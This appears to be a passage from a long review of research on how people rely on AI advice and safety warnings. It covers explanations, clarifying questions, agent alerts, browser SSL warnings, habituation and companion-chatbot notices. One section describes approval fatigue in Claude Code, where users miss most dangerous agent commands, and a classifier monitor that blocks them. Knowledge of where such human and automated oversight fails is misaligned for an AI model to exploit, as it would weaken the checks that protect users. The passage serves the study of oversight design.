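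Tone affects whether people agree with a chatbot, even if its words express no doubt. Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026), in *The Decision to Verify*, gave 199 people six obscure factual questions, such as which man-eating animal has killed the most people, and a chatbot that was right on three of them. They randomly assigned each person either a warm, friendly chatbot or a neutral one. Participants could search the web, and a browser extension recorded the pages they visited. When the chatbot was wrong, people agreed with the warm version more often than the neutral one.

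Yazan and colleagues found that even when people had easy access to a search engine, whether they checked an answer depended mostly on their existing attitudes, such as how much they already trusted chatbots. Some participants checked every answer, including the right ones, and others never checked at all. The average effect of a warning can therefore mislead a designer, because the warning may do nothing for people who never check and only slow down those who always do.

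### Explanations that make wrong answers more convincing

Experiments mostly don't show that explanations help people spot an AI's bad reasoning, although some researchers have argued for explanations as a safety measure for that reason.

In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) first watched 16 people use ChatGPT while thinking aloud. The participants relied on the supporting details in an answer, looked for sources and became suspicious when the chatbot contradicted itself. The researchers then ran an experiment in which 308 people answered difficult factual questions with the help of a fictional AI called Theta. They varied whether Theta's answer was right, included an explanation and included clickable sources, and each participant saw every combination.

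Explanations made people rely more on the model's answers, whether right or wrong. An explanation gives details that support the answer, not a record of how the model arrived at it, so a wrong answer can come with a fluent and detailed case in its favour. *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (Si, Goyal and colleagues) reports the same problem in a fact-checking experiment with 80 crowd workers. People who read the AI's explanations worked faster than people with a search engine and were about as accurate overall, but they relied too much on the AI when its explanation was wrong.

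Links to sources did better in Kim and colleagues' experiment with Theta. They raised reliance on right answers, though by less than explanations did, and lowered reliance on wrong ones. Links are among the few measures compared in this way that seem to do both. Blanchard and colleagues attribute the difference to how easily people can check an answer. A link makes checking easier, while an explanation may only make the answer feel complete.

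The benefit depends on whether the links lead to useful sources. Kim and colleagues cite an evaluation of AI search engines that found frequent inaccurate sources and unsupported statements, and they note that participants in their earlier medical experiment rarely clicked on the links. In a screenshot, a page with bad links would look as well sourced as one with good links.

Participants also relied less on a wrong answer when its explanation contradicted itself than when the explanation was consistent or there was none. This is the weakest of the comparisons, because the researchers used contradictions that had arisen naturally in the AI's output. Only 3 of the 12 explanations for wrong answers had them, and those three questions may have differed from the others in some other way. If the result holds up, editing the AI's text for consistency would make it read better but remove one of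 the few clues that an answer is wrong.

Explanations and sources each made people more confident in their final answers and less likely to want to ask a follow-up question. People also rated the AI's justification more highly when they saw an explanation or sources, even though explanations made them more likely to accept wrong answers.

### Added steps

*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) is the best-known experiment on friction, though it predates modern chatbots. Participants made decisions about nutrition with suggestions from an AI that was sometimes wrong. Cognitive forcing functions, which prompt people to think before accepting a suggestion, reduced overreliance, but simply adding an explanation did not.

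Participants rated the forcing designs worse than the designs that let them accept bad advice. A team that chose its interface by user preference would probably have rejected the safer options. Ibrahim and colleagues cite the same experiment for the finding that people who don't enjoy effortful thinking are more likely to overrely, so a measure that depends on effort may suit them least. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*, add that forcing functions risk causing underreliance, which the jar estimates show.

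In a recent experiment, however, an extra step made people less careful. Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Is That Clear?*, studied clarifying questions, which AI assistants increasingly ask before they answer. They gave 180 people everyday decisions, such as choosing earbuds, renting a flat or arranging a group dinner, each with three firm requirements. Half of the participants answered two questions about their preferences before they saw the assistant's plan, and the other half went straight to the plan.

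Every participant saw three plans. One met all the requirements, and the other two each broke one. In one task, for example, a smart lock had to be working within a week. The assistant asked whether the user wanted to install it personally and followed that preference, but recommended a lock that would take two weeks to arrive. The brief was on the same screen as the plan, so anyone who compared them could have caught the mistake.

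| | Went straight to the plan | Answered two questions first |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted a correct plan unchanged | 61% | 76% |
| Accepted a faulty plan unchanged | 39% | 52% |
| Difference | 22 points | 24 points |
| Average time spent reviewing a plan | 81 seconds | 55 seconds |

The questions raised acceptance of good and bad plans by similar amounts, so people's ability to tell them apart hardly changed. People who had answered the questions spent less time reading the plan, felt less need to double-check it and were more satisfied with the assistant. Their ratings of trust in the assistant did not differ significantly from the other group's, so a survey about trust would not have shown the change.

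The effect was strongest when the mistake concerned a topic that the assistant had asked about. Participants accepted 60% of those plans, compared with 43% of plans whose mistake lay elsewhere. Zheng and colleagues suggest that answering a question makes people feel that a topic has been dealt with. They also note that people who answered questions got plans that fitted their stated preferences, while the others got one of the two options at random. Those who answered may therefore have accepted more plans partly because the plans suited them better. The experiment can't separate these two explanations.

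Acceptance of faulty plans is an imperfect measure of overreliance in this experiment too, because someone might have asked for a change out of taste without noticing the mistake. A stricter measure is whether people described the mistake to the assistant. They did so for 38% of faulty plans without the questions and 30% with them, a difference that could be due to chance.

People didn't always act on the mistakes they noticed. After the tasks, the researchers explained each mistake and asked participants whether they had spotted it at the time. In 24% of the cases where people said yes, they had left the faulty paragraph alone. Some of them may have overstated, in hindsight, what they had noticed. If their answers were accurate, a design that got everyone to notice the problem would still have left a good number of people with a bad plan.

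These results make the word "friction" less useful, because it covers both clarifying questions and forced pauses. Both delay the answer, but the question seems to have reassured people rather than prompted them to stop and think. On the painkiller page, asking "Do you have any allergies?" before showing the answer might make users more willing to take aspirin with a blood thinner, because the assistant would appear to have considered their medical history. Nobody has tested that, but it is similar enough to the smart lock case to be worth testing before anyone adds the question.

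### Warnings when an agent does the work

An AI agent carries out a task for the user, such as sorting through job applications or booking a trip, instead of just giving advice. The user mostly sees the result, and may have less reason to examine each step than someone who asked for advice.

*Are You Sure?* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) tested three kinds of warning on 303 people, most of whom used AI every day or frequently. Each person did three realistic tasks with an agent, from a set of nine that included writing cover letters, searching the web and handling email. The researchers arranged for the agent's work to go wrong in every task. Afterwards they asked whether the participant had noticed anything unusual or questionable, and counted both "yes" and "unsure" as noticing.

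| Warning | How it appeared | Noticed something wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Static disclaimer | Once, at the start | 8.6% |
| Persistent reminder | An icon and a short warning with each response | 20.0% |
| Interrupting alert | A box that stopped work when the agent's output looked suspicious | 25.0% |

Only 24% of the people with the static disclaimer noticed it, so its wording could have had a limited effect at most. The alert did much better, but people still missed three quarters of the problems. Far fewer people could say what had gone wrong. With the static disclaimer, 2.7% described the problem correctly.

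Interruption helped most when the result was easy to check. In the cover letter task, the share of people who noticed something rose from 6.3% with the static disclaimer to 40% with the alert, and in the web search task it rose from 9.8% to 50%. In the travel and email tasks it reached only 15%. Li and colleagues attribute the difference to the effort of checking, since a strange cover letter is obvious on a second reading but an itinerary takes effort to verify. This fits the results for sources and for the jars, where people dropped the advice once it took some work to use.

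Li and colleagues give the group sizes as 101, 103 and 99 when describing their method, but as 183, 60 and 60 in their results tables. With either set of sizes, the five-point difference between the reminder and the alert could be chance. If the alert group had 60 people, only about 20 did each task, so the figures for single tasks are rough. The alert's advantage over the static disclaimer is large enough to remain credible despite these problems, provided that the researchers assigned people to groups at random, as they report.

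The experiment also had no group without a warning and no task in which the agent did its job properly, so it can't show how often each design would make people distrust good work. The alert also had an unusual advantage, because it appeared when there really was something to find. A deployed product would need software to decide when output looks suspicious, and that software would sometimes be wrong. After enough false alarms, people might well learn to dismiss the alert, as one would expect from Cranor's work on security indicators.

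Some participants took the warnings as a reason to relax. People who saw the reminder or the alert but still missed the problem often said afterwards that they trusted the agent more. One said the alert "improved my overall sense of safety". That user saw the warning as evidence that the company behind the product was careful. A grader assessing the warning by its content would have no reason to expect this, because the warning is written to make people careful.

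### Crowd workers, invented stakes and single sessions

Random assignment makes the comparisons within these experiments trustworthy, but it doesn't make the participants or their situation typical. Most participants came from online platforms where people take part in studies for pay. For their experiment on clarifying questions, Zheng and colleagues accepted only workers who had completed at least 200 studies with an approval rate above 99%, and excluded eight who failed attention checks. People with that record are used to reading instructions closely, whereas a person with a headache who opens a chatbot on a phone hasn't been screened this way.

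The procedures also made sure that people looked at the screen. Yazan and colleagues kept the "next" button inactive for ten seconds and then asked which option the chatbot had chosen. In the clarifying-question experiment, participants had to spend at least 20 seconds with each plan. These precautions are sensible for studying what people do with information they have seen. But they mean that we may learn little from an experiment about whether ordinary users would see a footer, which was the step where the invented thorough warning lost most of its readers. A participant who has to look at the answer is a little like a model judge that has to inspect the page. In the agent experiment, where people were not under that pressure, most never noticed the disclaimer.

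Bo and colleagues had participants answer each question alone before seeing the advice, which the researchers acknowledge is itself a kind of cognitive forcing. The plain-answer group was therefore thinking harder than many real users would, so overreliance could be higher outside the laboratory.

Participants in these studies had little at stake. In Bo and colleagues' study, they could earn at most 26 cents in bonuses and earned 7 cents on average. Participants in the clarifying-question experiment were promised 20 pence for careful answers, and everyone who finished and passed the checks received it. With real stakes, people may check more carefully because they will be taking the medicine themselves, or they may be in pain and in a hurry and accept the first answer that sounds right. Experiments with invented patients can't show which is more common.

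The results also depend on which mistakes are planted. Zheng and colleagues ran a pilot with 21 people to choose the kind of error. Six spotted a plan that broke a stated requirement, but only one spotted a factual error that contradicted the plan's own sources. The researchers used broken requirements in the main experiment because the factual errors were so hard to find that no design could have looked much better or worse than another. This was reasonable, but it means the results apply to errors people have some chance of catching. If newer models make fewer mistakes and the remaining ones are harder to see, a warning to read carefully may achieve less than it did here, while a link to a good source may become more useful.

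Results from one task also transfer poorly to another. With the same 400 people and the same four designs, the ranking on the LSAT logic questions differed from the ranking on the jars. The disclaimer had the best discrimination on the logic questions, highlighting was slightly ahead on the jars, and the implicit answer fell from second place to last. Someone designing a medical chatbot has no obvious way to tell which task is more like a question about painkillers.

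The biggest gap in these experiments is their short duration. Half of Bo and colleagues' participants finished within ten minutes, the clarifying-question experiment typically took 17 minutes, and the agent experiment took about 40. Bo and colleagues showed participants their disclaimer four times. They say its effect may fade as users get used to it, and they suspect it works best on new users or in short interactions.

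## Field experiments and records from deployed products

Browser security warnings are probably the most thoroughly studied safety messages in everyday software. They interrupt people trying to reach a website, and browser makers can record millions of their responses without paying them or bringing them into a laboratory.

*Alice in Warningland* (Akhawe and Felt, 2013) analysed 25.4 million warnings shown to Firefox and Chrome users in the spring and summer of 2013. Malware and phishing warnings appear when a site is on Google's list of dangerous sites. SSL warnings appear when the browser can't confirm that it has a private connection to the genuine site. Each warning filled the page, and users could either leave or click through to the site.

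| Warning | Clicked through in Firefox | Clicked through in Chrome |
|---|---|---|
| Malware | 7.2% | 23.2% |
| Phishing | 9.1% | 18.0% |
| SSL | 33.0% | 70.2% |

Security specialists had often claimed that people ignore such messages. For five of these six warnings, most people turned back.

In two earlier laboratory studies, between 55% and 80% of participants clicked through a Firefox SSL warning that looked much like the 2013 version, compared with 33% in the field. Changes to the wording may explain some of the difference, but 46% of the participants in one study said they had clicked through because they felt safe in the laboratory or wanted to finish the task. In another study, which used a bank's website, 53% of all participants ignored the warning, but only 36% of those logging in with their own passwords did.

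The experiments on AI advice couldn't show whether having something to lose would make people more or less careful. It seems to have made people more careful about browser warnings.

### Why Chrome users clicked through more often

Chrome users ignored SSL warnings about twice as often as Firefox users. Getting past the warning took one click in Chrome and three in Firefox, but this may not explain the gap, because Chrome's click-through rates were also higher for malware and phishing warnings, where Chrome required an extra click. The two browsers also had different users, and Chrome blocked some important sites completely when their certificates failed, so its users never had the chance to heed a warning about them. Akhawe and Felt estimated that this blocking could account for up to 15 points of the 37-point gap.

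*Experimenting At Scale With Google Chrome's SSL Warning* reports a field experiment by Felt, Almuhimedi and colleagues. For ten days in August 2013, they randomly assigned some Chrome users to see a copy of the Firefox warning. Users clicked through 56.1% of the copies and 67.9% of Chrome's own warnings, so the page design accounted for about 12 points of the gap between the two browsers' click-through rates. The real Firefox warning ended with a pop-up that the copy lacked, which the researchers estimated might account for another 8 points.

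They also tested images and styling, which made little or no difference. Some earlier research had found that people behave more cooperatively when they can see a picture of watching eyes, so one version of Chrome's warning included a policeman staring at the reader. The click-through rate was 68.9%, slightly worse than without the policeman. A drawing of a criminal lowered it to 66.5%, a real but tiny improvement. Restyling the Firefox copy to match Google's other products had no effect.

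The extra click also had almost no effect, since 98% of the people who took the first step past the copy of the Firefox warning also took the second. The pop-up in the real Firefox, which contained technical details about the error, stopped about 15% of the people who reached it. It seems that once people have decided to continue, a second button rarely changes their minds, although a more demanding step sometimes can.

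### A redesign that people obeyed without understanding

Google then tried to write a better warning. In *Improving SSL Warnings* (2015), Felt, Ainslie and colleagues wanted people to understand the danger or, failing that, to turn back anyway. They followed the research on warnings closely, removing technical terms and lowering the reading level from about eleventh grade to between sixth and seventh grade. The new title was "Your connection is not private". They also made the safe choice a bright blue button and hid the option to proceed behind a small link marked "Advanced". They call this opinionated design, because the layout steers people toward a choice even if they don't read the text.

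A field experiment randomly assigned users of pre-release versions of Chrome to four versions of a warning, and each group saw more than 4,000 warnings. The experiment measured adherence, which is the share of warnings after which people turned back.

| Text | Design | Adherence |
|---|---|---|
| Old | Old | 30.9% |
| New | Old | 32.1% |
| New | New, grey background | 58.3% |
| New | New, yellow background | 53.3% |

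The new text had very little effect on its own, while the new design raised adherence by another 26 points. Nobody saw the old text in the new design, so the experiment can't show whether the simpler wording helped once the button was there. The researchers had also considered a yellow background to signal a moderate risk, but it did worse than the grey.

When Google released the grey version to everyone, adherence rose from 37% to 62%, and it was still 61% several months later. Each figure comes from more than 20 million warnings.

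The researchers measured understanding separately, with one-question surveys that people answered to get past a website's paywall. In one, people had to say whether ignoring the error while checking their email might give their computer malware or let a hacker read their email. The share who correctly chose the hacker rose from 37.7% with Chrome's old text to 49.2% with the new text, which is no better than guessing. In another, people had to say what a hacker might see if someone ignored the warning on a bank's website. Only 18% chose bank statements, the same as with the old text, and 65% thought everything listed was at risk, including documents on their own computer.

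This does not fit the simple formula in which people must notice, understand, believe and then act. Many people acted safely here without understanding the danger, presumably because the page made leaving easy. A model judge asked to rate clarity would have had good reason to prefer the new text, but the text was the part of the redesign that barely changed behaviour.

After the redesign, some people may have missed the "Advanced" link and thought they couldn't continue, or switched to another browser. Felt and colleagues had no direct way to count them, but they watched Google's help pages for complaints about a missing link and found none.

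### What a click-through rate leaves out

Logs from real products have advantages over laboratory data because the danger is real, users have their own reasons for using the product, and the samples are large enough to detect small effects. However, a log records only that someone clicked, not whether clicking was the right decision.

Akhawe and Felt judged nearly all malware and phishing warnings to be correct, so clicking through one usually does put the user in danger. An SSL warning, however, can also appear because a website's owner let a certificate expire or a hotel's Wi-Fi login page interfered with the connection. Weinberger and Felt, in *A Week to Remember*, believe that such false alarms are much more common than attacks, although nobody knows the actual rate. Someone who clicks through to a familiar site with an expired certificate may be making a sensible choice. When adherence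 rose from 37% to 62%, more people therefore turned back, but we don't know how many of them escaped an attack.

The click-through rate also depends on how often the browser repeats a warning. Akhawe and Felt give the example of a user who sees warnings on two sites, leaves the first and visits the second nine times. The same behavior would produce a rate of 50% in Firefox and 90% in Chrome. Firefox by default saved the user's decision to proceed, so it would record one departure and one click-through. Chrome showed the warning on every visit, so it would record one departure and nine click-throughs.

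Weinberger and Felt measured this effect by randomly assigning Chrome users to six rules for how long the browser remembered a decision to ignore a warning, from a single browsing session to three months. Across 1.6 million warnings, adherence varied from 56% to 70% depending on the rule. That difference is larger than the one between Chrome's own page and the Firefox copy, and it would not be visible in a screenshot.

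Weinberger and Felt couldn't identify mistakes directly, so they used what they called a regret rate. If someone ignored a warning and later heeded the same one, the researchers took this as a sign that the first decision had been wrong. The regret rate is also a proxy, though it is based on what people did, and the researchers acknowledge that it doesn't measure how anyone felt.

Which warnings are counted can change the result. Akhawe and Felt originally measured Firefox's SSL click-through rate at 4.3%, because they included warnings inside small frames within a page, which users might never notice. The rate was 33.0% when they counted only warnings that filled the whole tab, so the original figure would have made the warning seem far more persuasive than it was.

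Logs also reveal little about why people click. In Chrome, 47% of the people who clicked through an SSL warning did so within 1.5 seconds. They might not have read it, or they might have recognized a site that always produced the same error. Akhawe and Felt found signs of both fatigue and attention. People clicked through the most common type of error fastest and most often, which suggests they had got used to it. But the click-through rate varied from 57.4% for expired certificates to 81.8% for certificates from an unrecognized issuer, so at least some people probably read the text.

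Almuhimedi, Felt and colleagues found in *Your Reputation Precedes You* that Chrome users consistently heeded malware warnings about sites that were new to them, but on some days ignored more than half of the warnings about sites they had visited before. Their trust in a familiar site may have outweighed the warning, even though a site that was safe last week can carry malware today.

*An Experience Sampling Study of User Reactions to Browser Warnings* (Malkin and Egelman, 2018) reports a survey that asked more than 6,000 Chrome and Firefox users, at the moment they met a real warning, why they heeded or ignored it. They gave many reasons, which depended on the situation. No single failure, such as habituation, explained most of the bad decisions.

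### How repetition wears warnings down

Habituation is still a serious problem for messages that appear often. In *How Polymorphic Warnings Reduce Habituation in the Brain*, Anderson, Kirwan and colleagues showed with brain scans that activity in the visual processing areas drops sharply the second time someone sees a warning, and keeps falling after that. The drop was smaller for polymorphic warnings, which change their appearance each time they are shown.

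In *Tuning Out Security Warnings*, Vance, Jenkins and colleagues tracked fifteen people's attention to security warnings over five consecutive days. Each day, the participants lay in a brain scanner and looked at pictures of warnings mixed with ordinary software screens, while an eye tracker recorded where they looked. Their eyes stopped at an average of 9.1 points on a picture on the first day and 7.35 on the fifth. Attention only partly recovered overnight. Warnings that changed colour, gained a symbol or moved held people's attention better.

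Each session included 160 pictures of warnings, far more than anyone sees in a normal day, and people who look less at a familiar warning may still follow its advice. Vance and colleagues therefore ran a second experiment on people's own phones. Every weekday for three weeks, 102 students downloaded and ranked three Android apps from an app store that the researchers had secretly built. Before each download, a notice listed the permissions that the app required. The researchers had told the students to refuse any app that required any of four risky permissions, such as charging purchases to their credit card or deleting their photos, and had quizzed them to make sure they knew the list.

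At the start, students refused 87% of the risky apps. After three weeks, those who always saw the same notice refused 55%, while those whose notice kept changing in appearance refused 76%.

Unlike the browser logs, this experiment had a known right answer. The students also knew the rule, so a lack of understanding can't explain the decline. Some may have got bored with the study, or noticed that nothing bad happened when they broke the rule. Those explanations are less likely to account for the 21-point gap between the groups, since the researchers assigned students at random. The groups were fairly small, though, with 55 and 47 students, and another 32 people dropped out.

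Adherence fell sharply in three weeks among the students but held steady for months after Chrome's redesign, probably because the students saw warnings much more often. They saw almost five permission notices every weekday, while most Chrome users saw at most one SSL warning a month. To predict how long a warning will keep working, a designer first needs to estimate how often people will see it.

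*The Fog of Warnings* (Vance, Eargle and colleagues, 2025) reports two field experiments and one brain-imaging experiment on habituation to ordinary notifications. This habituation can carry over to security warnings that people have never seen before, even if they can consciously tell the two apart. Giving the warning a different look, or a different way of responding to it, reduced the problem. People may therefore already be habituated to a new chatbot pop-up when they first see it if it resembles a cookie notice. A test that shows the pop-up by itself could miss this effect, whether the participants are people or models.

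### Permission prompts in coding agents

Coding agents produce far more safety prompts than browsers do. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, originally asked users for approval before it ran a command or changed a file. Approving the wrong action can delete someone's work. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (2026) describes "approval fatigue", in which people who repeatedly click "approve" stop paying close attention to what they are approving.

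Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of prompts. That figure alone doesn't prove users are careless. Suppose 30 requests in every 1,000 are dangerous. A perfect reviewer would reject those 30 and approve 97%. Someone who rejected 30 requests at random would also approve 97%, but catch only about one of the dangerous ones. Anthropic notes that most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands.

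To tell those reviewers apart, someone has to know which requests are dangerous. Anthropic tested people with deliberately dangerous commands, and the software blog Hyrax reports the results. People blocked 143 of 1,053 commands, or 13.6%. They blocked about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The decline fits the evidence on habituation, but people missed about five out of six dangerous commands even before they had much time to get tired. Showing fewer prompts might prevent the decline without fixing the larger problem, which may be that many users can't recognize a dangerous command.

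Hyrax reports that users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code proposes before starting work, and infers that they read plans carefully but approve individual commands by reflex. That may be right, but people can also reject a plan because they prefer a different approach, so the higher rejection rate for plans may reflect users' preferences more than how carefully they read.

An approval rate also doesn't measure other kinds of supervision. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* describes an Anthropic study in which experienced users let the agent run without approving each step more often than beginners did, but also interrupted it more often. A log of approvals would make the experienced users look less careful, although they may have started monitoring the agent's work instead of reviewing each prompt.

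Approval figures are also subject to selection bias. Claude Code has long let users turn off all permission prompts, though Anthropic describes this as unsafe in most situations. The people who find the prompts most annoying can turn them off, and they then drop out of the figures. If a company adds friction and looks only at the users who put up with it, the measure may seem to work better than it does.

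Anthropic responded by making an automatic mode the default for several types of account in August 2026. A classifier, an AI system that sorts commands into safe and dangerous, now does most of the checking. In the test with dangerous commands, it blocked 937 (89%), and its performance didn't fall in longer sessions. Anthropic benefits commercially when its agents run for longer without stopping, so outside replication would be valuable, but the gap between 13.6% and 89% is very large. The result is a good argument for taking routine checks away from users. It doesn't show that an AI could have predicted how users would respond to the prompts, and Anthropic needed people to find out how many dangerous commands users missed.

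### How often people question a chatbot

Chatbots rarely have a button that records whether someone accepted an answer, so researchers have to infer this from the person's next message. Biswas and Lin (2026), in *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, did this for 489,283 pairs of a chatbot answer and the user's reply. Some pairs came from conversations that people had shared publicly, and the rest came from the conversations of ChatGPT users who had agreed to let researchers collect them. In 368,644 of the pairs, the user was replying to a claim or recommendation that could have been checked.

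Users questioned 28.7% of these answers. Biswas and Lin counted an answer as questioned if the user checked it, such as by asking "What is your source?", or challenged it, such as by pointing out an error. They counted the other 71.3% as accepted because the user carried on without visible doubt.

The 71.3% figure does not measure overreliance, because nobody established which answers were wrong. The records also don't show whether users clicked a source or looked the answer up elsewhere. A person who confirmed a dose on a hospital's website and then typed "thanks, and can I take it with food?" would count as having accepted the answer. If that person had taken the pill and never replied, the records would not include the exchange.

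An AI model sorted the replies, and one human reviewer checked some of its labels. The reviewer agreed with 89% of the "checking" labels and 92% of the "challenging" labels, but looked only at replies the model had put in those two categories, so we don't know how many such replies the model missed. The 28.7% is best read as a rough estimate of how often people express doubt to the chatbot itself.

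In the records, almost a third of the answers (31.9%) referred to research, experts or some other outside authority, but only 1.33% contained a written web address. The saved conversations may be missing some links that users saw on screen. Even so, if links help people reject wrong answers, as they did in Kim and colleagues' experiment with the fictional AI Theta, many users may seldom have had that help.

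Answers that expressed uncertainty tended to get more questions from users, but this can't show that the uncertain wording caused them. Difficult questions probably make chatbots hedge more and also make users more doubtful. Kim and colleagues' medical experiment attached the phrases at random, so it is much better evidence of what such wording does. The logs are still useful for learning how often real users see it.

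### Prompts and labels on social media

Social media companies have tried similar measures when people share something. In 2020, Twitter began asking users who were about to share an article they hadn't opened whether they wanted to read it first. The company reported that people opened articles 40% more often after seeing the prompt, and that some then decided not to share. Opening an article isn't the same as reading it, but Twitter was at least measuring what people did during ordinary use of the site.

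TikTok tested a label on videos whose claims fact-checkers couldn't verify, along with a second message that appeared if a viewer tried to share the video. The company reported in 2021 that sharing fell by 24%. Because the label and the message were tested together, the figure doesn't show how much either would reduce sharing alone.

Neither result transfers easily to labels for AI-made content. TikTok's label gave viewers a reason to doubt a claim, whereas an "AI-made" label describes how someone produced a picture or video, and that picture or video may be accurate, false or a joke. If people share less of everything labelled, the label may be suppressing harmless material as well as deceptive material. A field test would need to measure both effects, just as a test of a chatbot warning has to measure underreliance. It should also look at unlabelled content, since people may start to assume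 that anything without a label is real.

### Required notices in companion chatbots

Lawmakers have required some interface measures before there was much evidence about their effects. The clearest case is companion chatbots, which people use for friendship, romance or emotional support.

New York's law took effect in November 2025. It requires companies to tell users that they are not communicating with a human, at the start of an interaction (though no more than once a day) and at least every three hours if it continues. California's Senate Bill 243, which took effect in January 2026, requires a notice that the chatbot is artificial if a reasonable person might otherwise think it was human. If the company knows a user is a minor, it must also remind them at least every three hours that the chatbot isn't human and that they should take a break. Both laws require companies to have a procedure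 for responding to users who express suicidal thoughts.

It isn't clear whether anyone has measured how the reminders change what users do, and California's law may not produce that evidence. From July 2027, companies must report each year how many times they referred users to crisis services and what procedures they have for dealing with suicidal thoughts. They don't have to report whether people stopped chatting after a reminder, or how they felt.

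The research on habituation gives some reason for doubt. Someone in New York who talks to a companion for four hours every evening would see the notice twice a night, or about 730 times a year. The laws set a minimum frequency and require the notices to be clear and conspicuous, but a company could use the same wording and appearance every time. Judging by the evidence from the students' phones, a notice that changed its appearance would probably keep people's attention longer.

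Drawing more attention to reminders that a chatbot isn't human might not be a good thing. The researchers Linnea Laestadius and Celeste Campos-Castillo have argued that the reminders could harm some of the people they are supposed to protect. Most people who seek out a companion chatbot already know that it is a machine, so they may learn nothing new from the reminder. For someone who is isolated and in distress, being reminded that their confidant isn't human could deepen the loneliness that led them to it. People may also confide in a chatbot because it isn't a person who could judge them, so a reminder might encourage them to disclose more. These arguments come from research on how people relate to chatbots, not from a trial of the reminders, but they are plausible enough that a company shouldn't assume the reminders are harmless.

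The laws make an ordinary experiment difficult, because a company can't legally withhold the notice from a comparison group. It could still randomly assign users to different wordings, or compare a reminder every three hours with one every hour. Researchers with access to usage data could also compare New York users with users in states without such a law, before and after November 2025. Session length would be the easiest outcome to collect, but on its own it would be a poor guide to whether the notice helped, because a shorter session could mean that someone went to bed or that a person in distress lost their only conversation that day.

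## What people and experts say compared with what users do

Few teams can run a randomised experiment on every warning they consider, so they more often ask users to rate a design or pay a specialist to review it. Neither method measures what people do with the interface, so both are proxies, like a model judge's grade. If an AI grader disagrees with human raters about a warning, the raters may be wrong about its effect.

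Even people's accounts of their own habits can mislead. In Zheng and colleagues' experiment on clarifying questions, 143 of the 180 participants said they always or often compare options and check details themselves when they use AI in daily life. Yet participants accepted nearly half of the faulty plans unchanged. Even if the other 37 had accepted every faulty plan they saw, the 143 would still have accepted about three in ten. They may be more careful with their own money, but a survey of their habits would have made them seem much more vigilant than they were in the experiment.

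### Preferences that reversed with the task

*Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI* (Buçinca, Lin and colleagues, 2020) compared two ways for an AI to explain its answers. Participants saw photographs of 24 plates of food, and the question was whether fat made up more than a certain percentage of the nutrients on each plate. A simulated AI explained its answers for half of the plates by showing pictures of four similar plates, and for the other half by listing the main ingredients it had recognised. Its answers were wrong for a quarter of the plates.

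In one experiment, 183 people predicted the AI's answer from its explanation. Researchers often use this task as a proxy because it tests whether people understand the AI. In the other experiment, people made their own decision about each plate, and 65 of them had both the AI's recommendation and its explanation on screen.

| | Similar plates | List of ingredients |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting the AI: trusted this version more | 58% | 42% |
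| Predicting the AI: preferred this version | 62% | 38% |
| Deciding for themselves: trusted this version more | 35% | 65% |
| Deciding for themselves: preferred this version | 37% | 63% |
| Deciding for themselves: correct when the AI was right | 78% | 81% |
| Deciding for themselves: correct when the AI was wrong | 63% | 48% |

People predicting the AI's answers preferred the pictures, while people making decisions preferred the ingredients, even though the ingredients made them worse at catching the AI's errors. Each question had only two possible answers, so the last row also gives overreliance, which was 52% with the ingredients and 37% with the pictures. Buçinca and colleagues repeated both experiments and got the same main results.

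The researchers think mental effort explains the difference. People found the ingredient lists harder to work through than the pictures. Those predicting the AI's answers had to do that work, and they preferred the easier pictures. Those making their own decisions could skip it and follow the AI's recommendation, and they may have taken a demanding explanation as a sign that the AI was competent.

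The preferences people gave in the prediction task happened to favour the safer design. A designer could not have known this, because people predicted the AI equally well with both explanations (64%). Ratings also matched performance in one comparison. People who saw either kind of explanation trusted the AI more than people who saw only a recommendation, and they answered more questions correctly (74% against 68%).

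Buçinca and colleagues then asked 11 people to make the same decisions while thinking aloud, a standard method for testing interfaces. Eight preferred the pictures, as people had in the prediction task. The sample is small. The researchers suspect that talking about the explanations made people study them more closely than they otherwise would. Many model judges also write out their reasoning before they give a grade, so their preferences, if they resemble people's at all, may be closest to those of people thinking aloud.

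### Lower trust without more editing

People may also become more suspicious of an AI without changing what they do. *PaperTrail* (Martin-Boyle, Leckey et al., 2026) tested an interface that splits a chatbot's answer into separate claims and matches each one to evidence in the source papers. The interface marks unsupported claims and shows relevant claims that the answer left out. Twenty-six NASA researchers did one task with this interface and another with ordinary source links, in random order. In each task, they had about 20 minutes to improve a 300-word AI-drafted text about research on Mars missions.

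Martin-Boyle and colleagues measured reliance by how much of the draft survived:

reliance = 1 − (words added, deleted or replaced ÷ words in the longer version)

A score of 1 means the person did not edit the draft. The count excluded common words such as "the" and changes to word endings.

Average trust in the AI, on a scale from 1 to 7, was 4.22 with the ordinary links and 3.68 with the detailed evidence, a statistically significant drop. Reliance was 0.73 with the links and 0.75 with the evidence, so people edited slightly less with the evidence, though that difference could easily be due to chance. A team that looked only at the trust survey would have concluded that the new interface made researchers more cautious.

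Participants' comments suggest why the caution had so little effect. Over half mentioned the time limit, and several complained that the system was slow. One said the time pressure made them depend on the AI more and check less. Participants also rated the new interface as less usable, which suggests that the evidence was hard to take in.

The experiment provides limited evidence about overreliance. Someone who checks a sentence and finds it correct has no reason to edit it, and the formula counts a changed adjective the same as a corrected number. The researchers also excluded 12 of the 38 people who finished, for reasons such as rushing or typing gibberish, and the remaining 26 are too few to rule out a modest change in editing.

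People who trusted the AI more also edited less when they had the ordinary links (a correlation of 0.57), but that relationship almost disappeared with the detailed evidence (0.06). These are rough estimates, but they suggest that stated trust can fail in the same way as a medical surrogate. A team could find that its trust survey closely matches behaviour on the old interface and still be misled by it about the new one.

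### How often people prefer what works

In ordinary software, users' preferences are a better guide to their performance than these experiments suggest. In *Measuring usability*, Nielsen and Levy (1994) examined 57 studies and found that users preferred the system they performed best with in 75% of them.

Hornbæk and Law later combined many usability studies and found a much weaker relationship. The average correlation between satisfaction, speed and success was about 0.2, so one would typically account for only 4% of the variation in another. Both findings may be right, since individual scores are noisy and much of that noise averages out when researchers compare whole systems. In *Correlations Among Prototypical Usability Metrics* (2009), an analysis of 90 usability tests, correlations were higher when people gave a rating after each task (0.44 to 0.60) than when they gave one rating at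 the end of the test (0.16 to 0.24).

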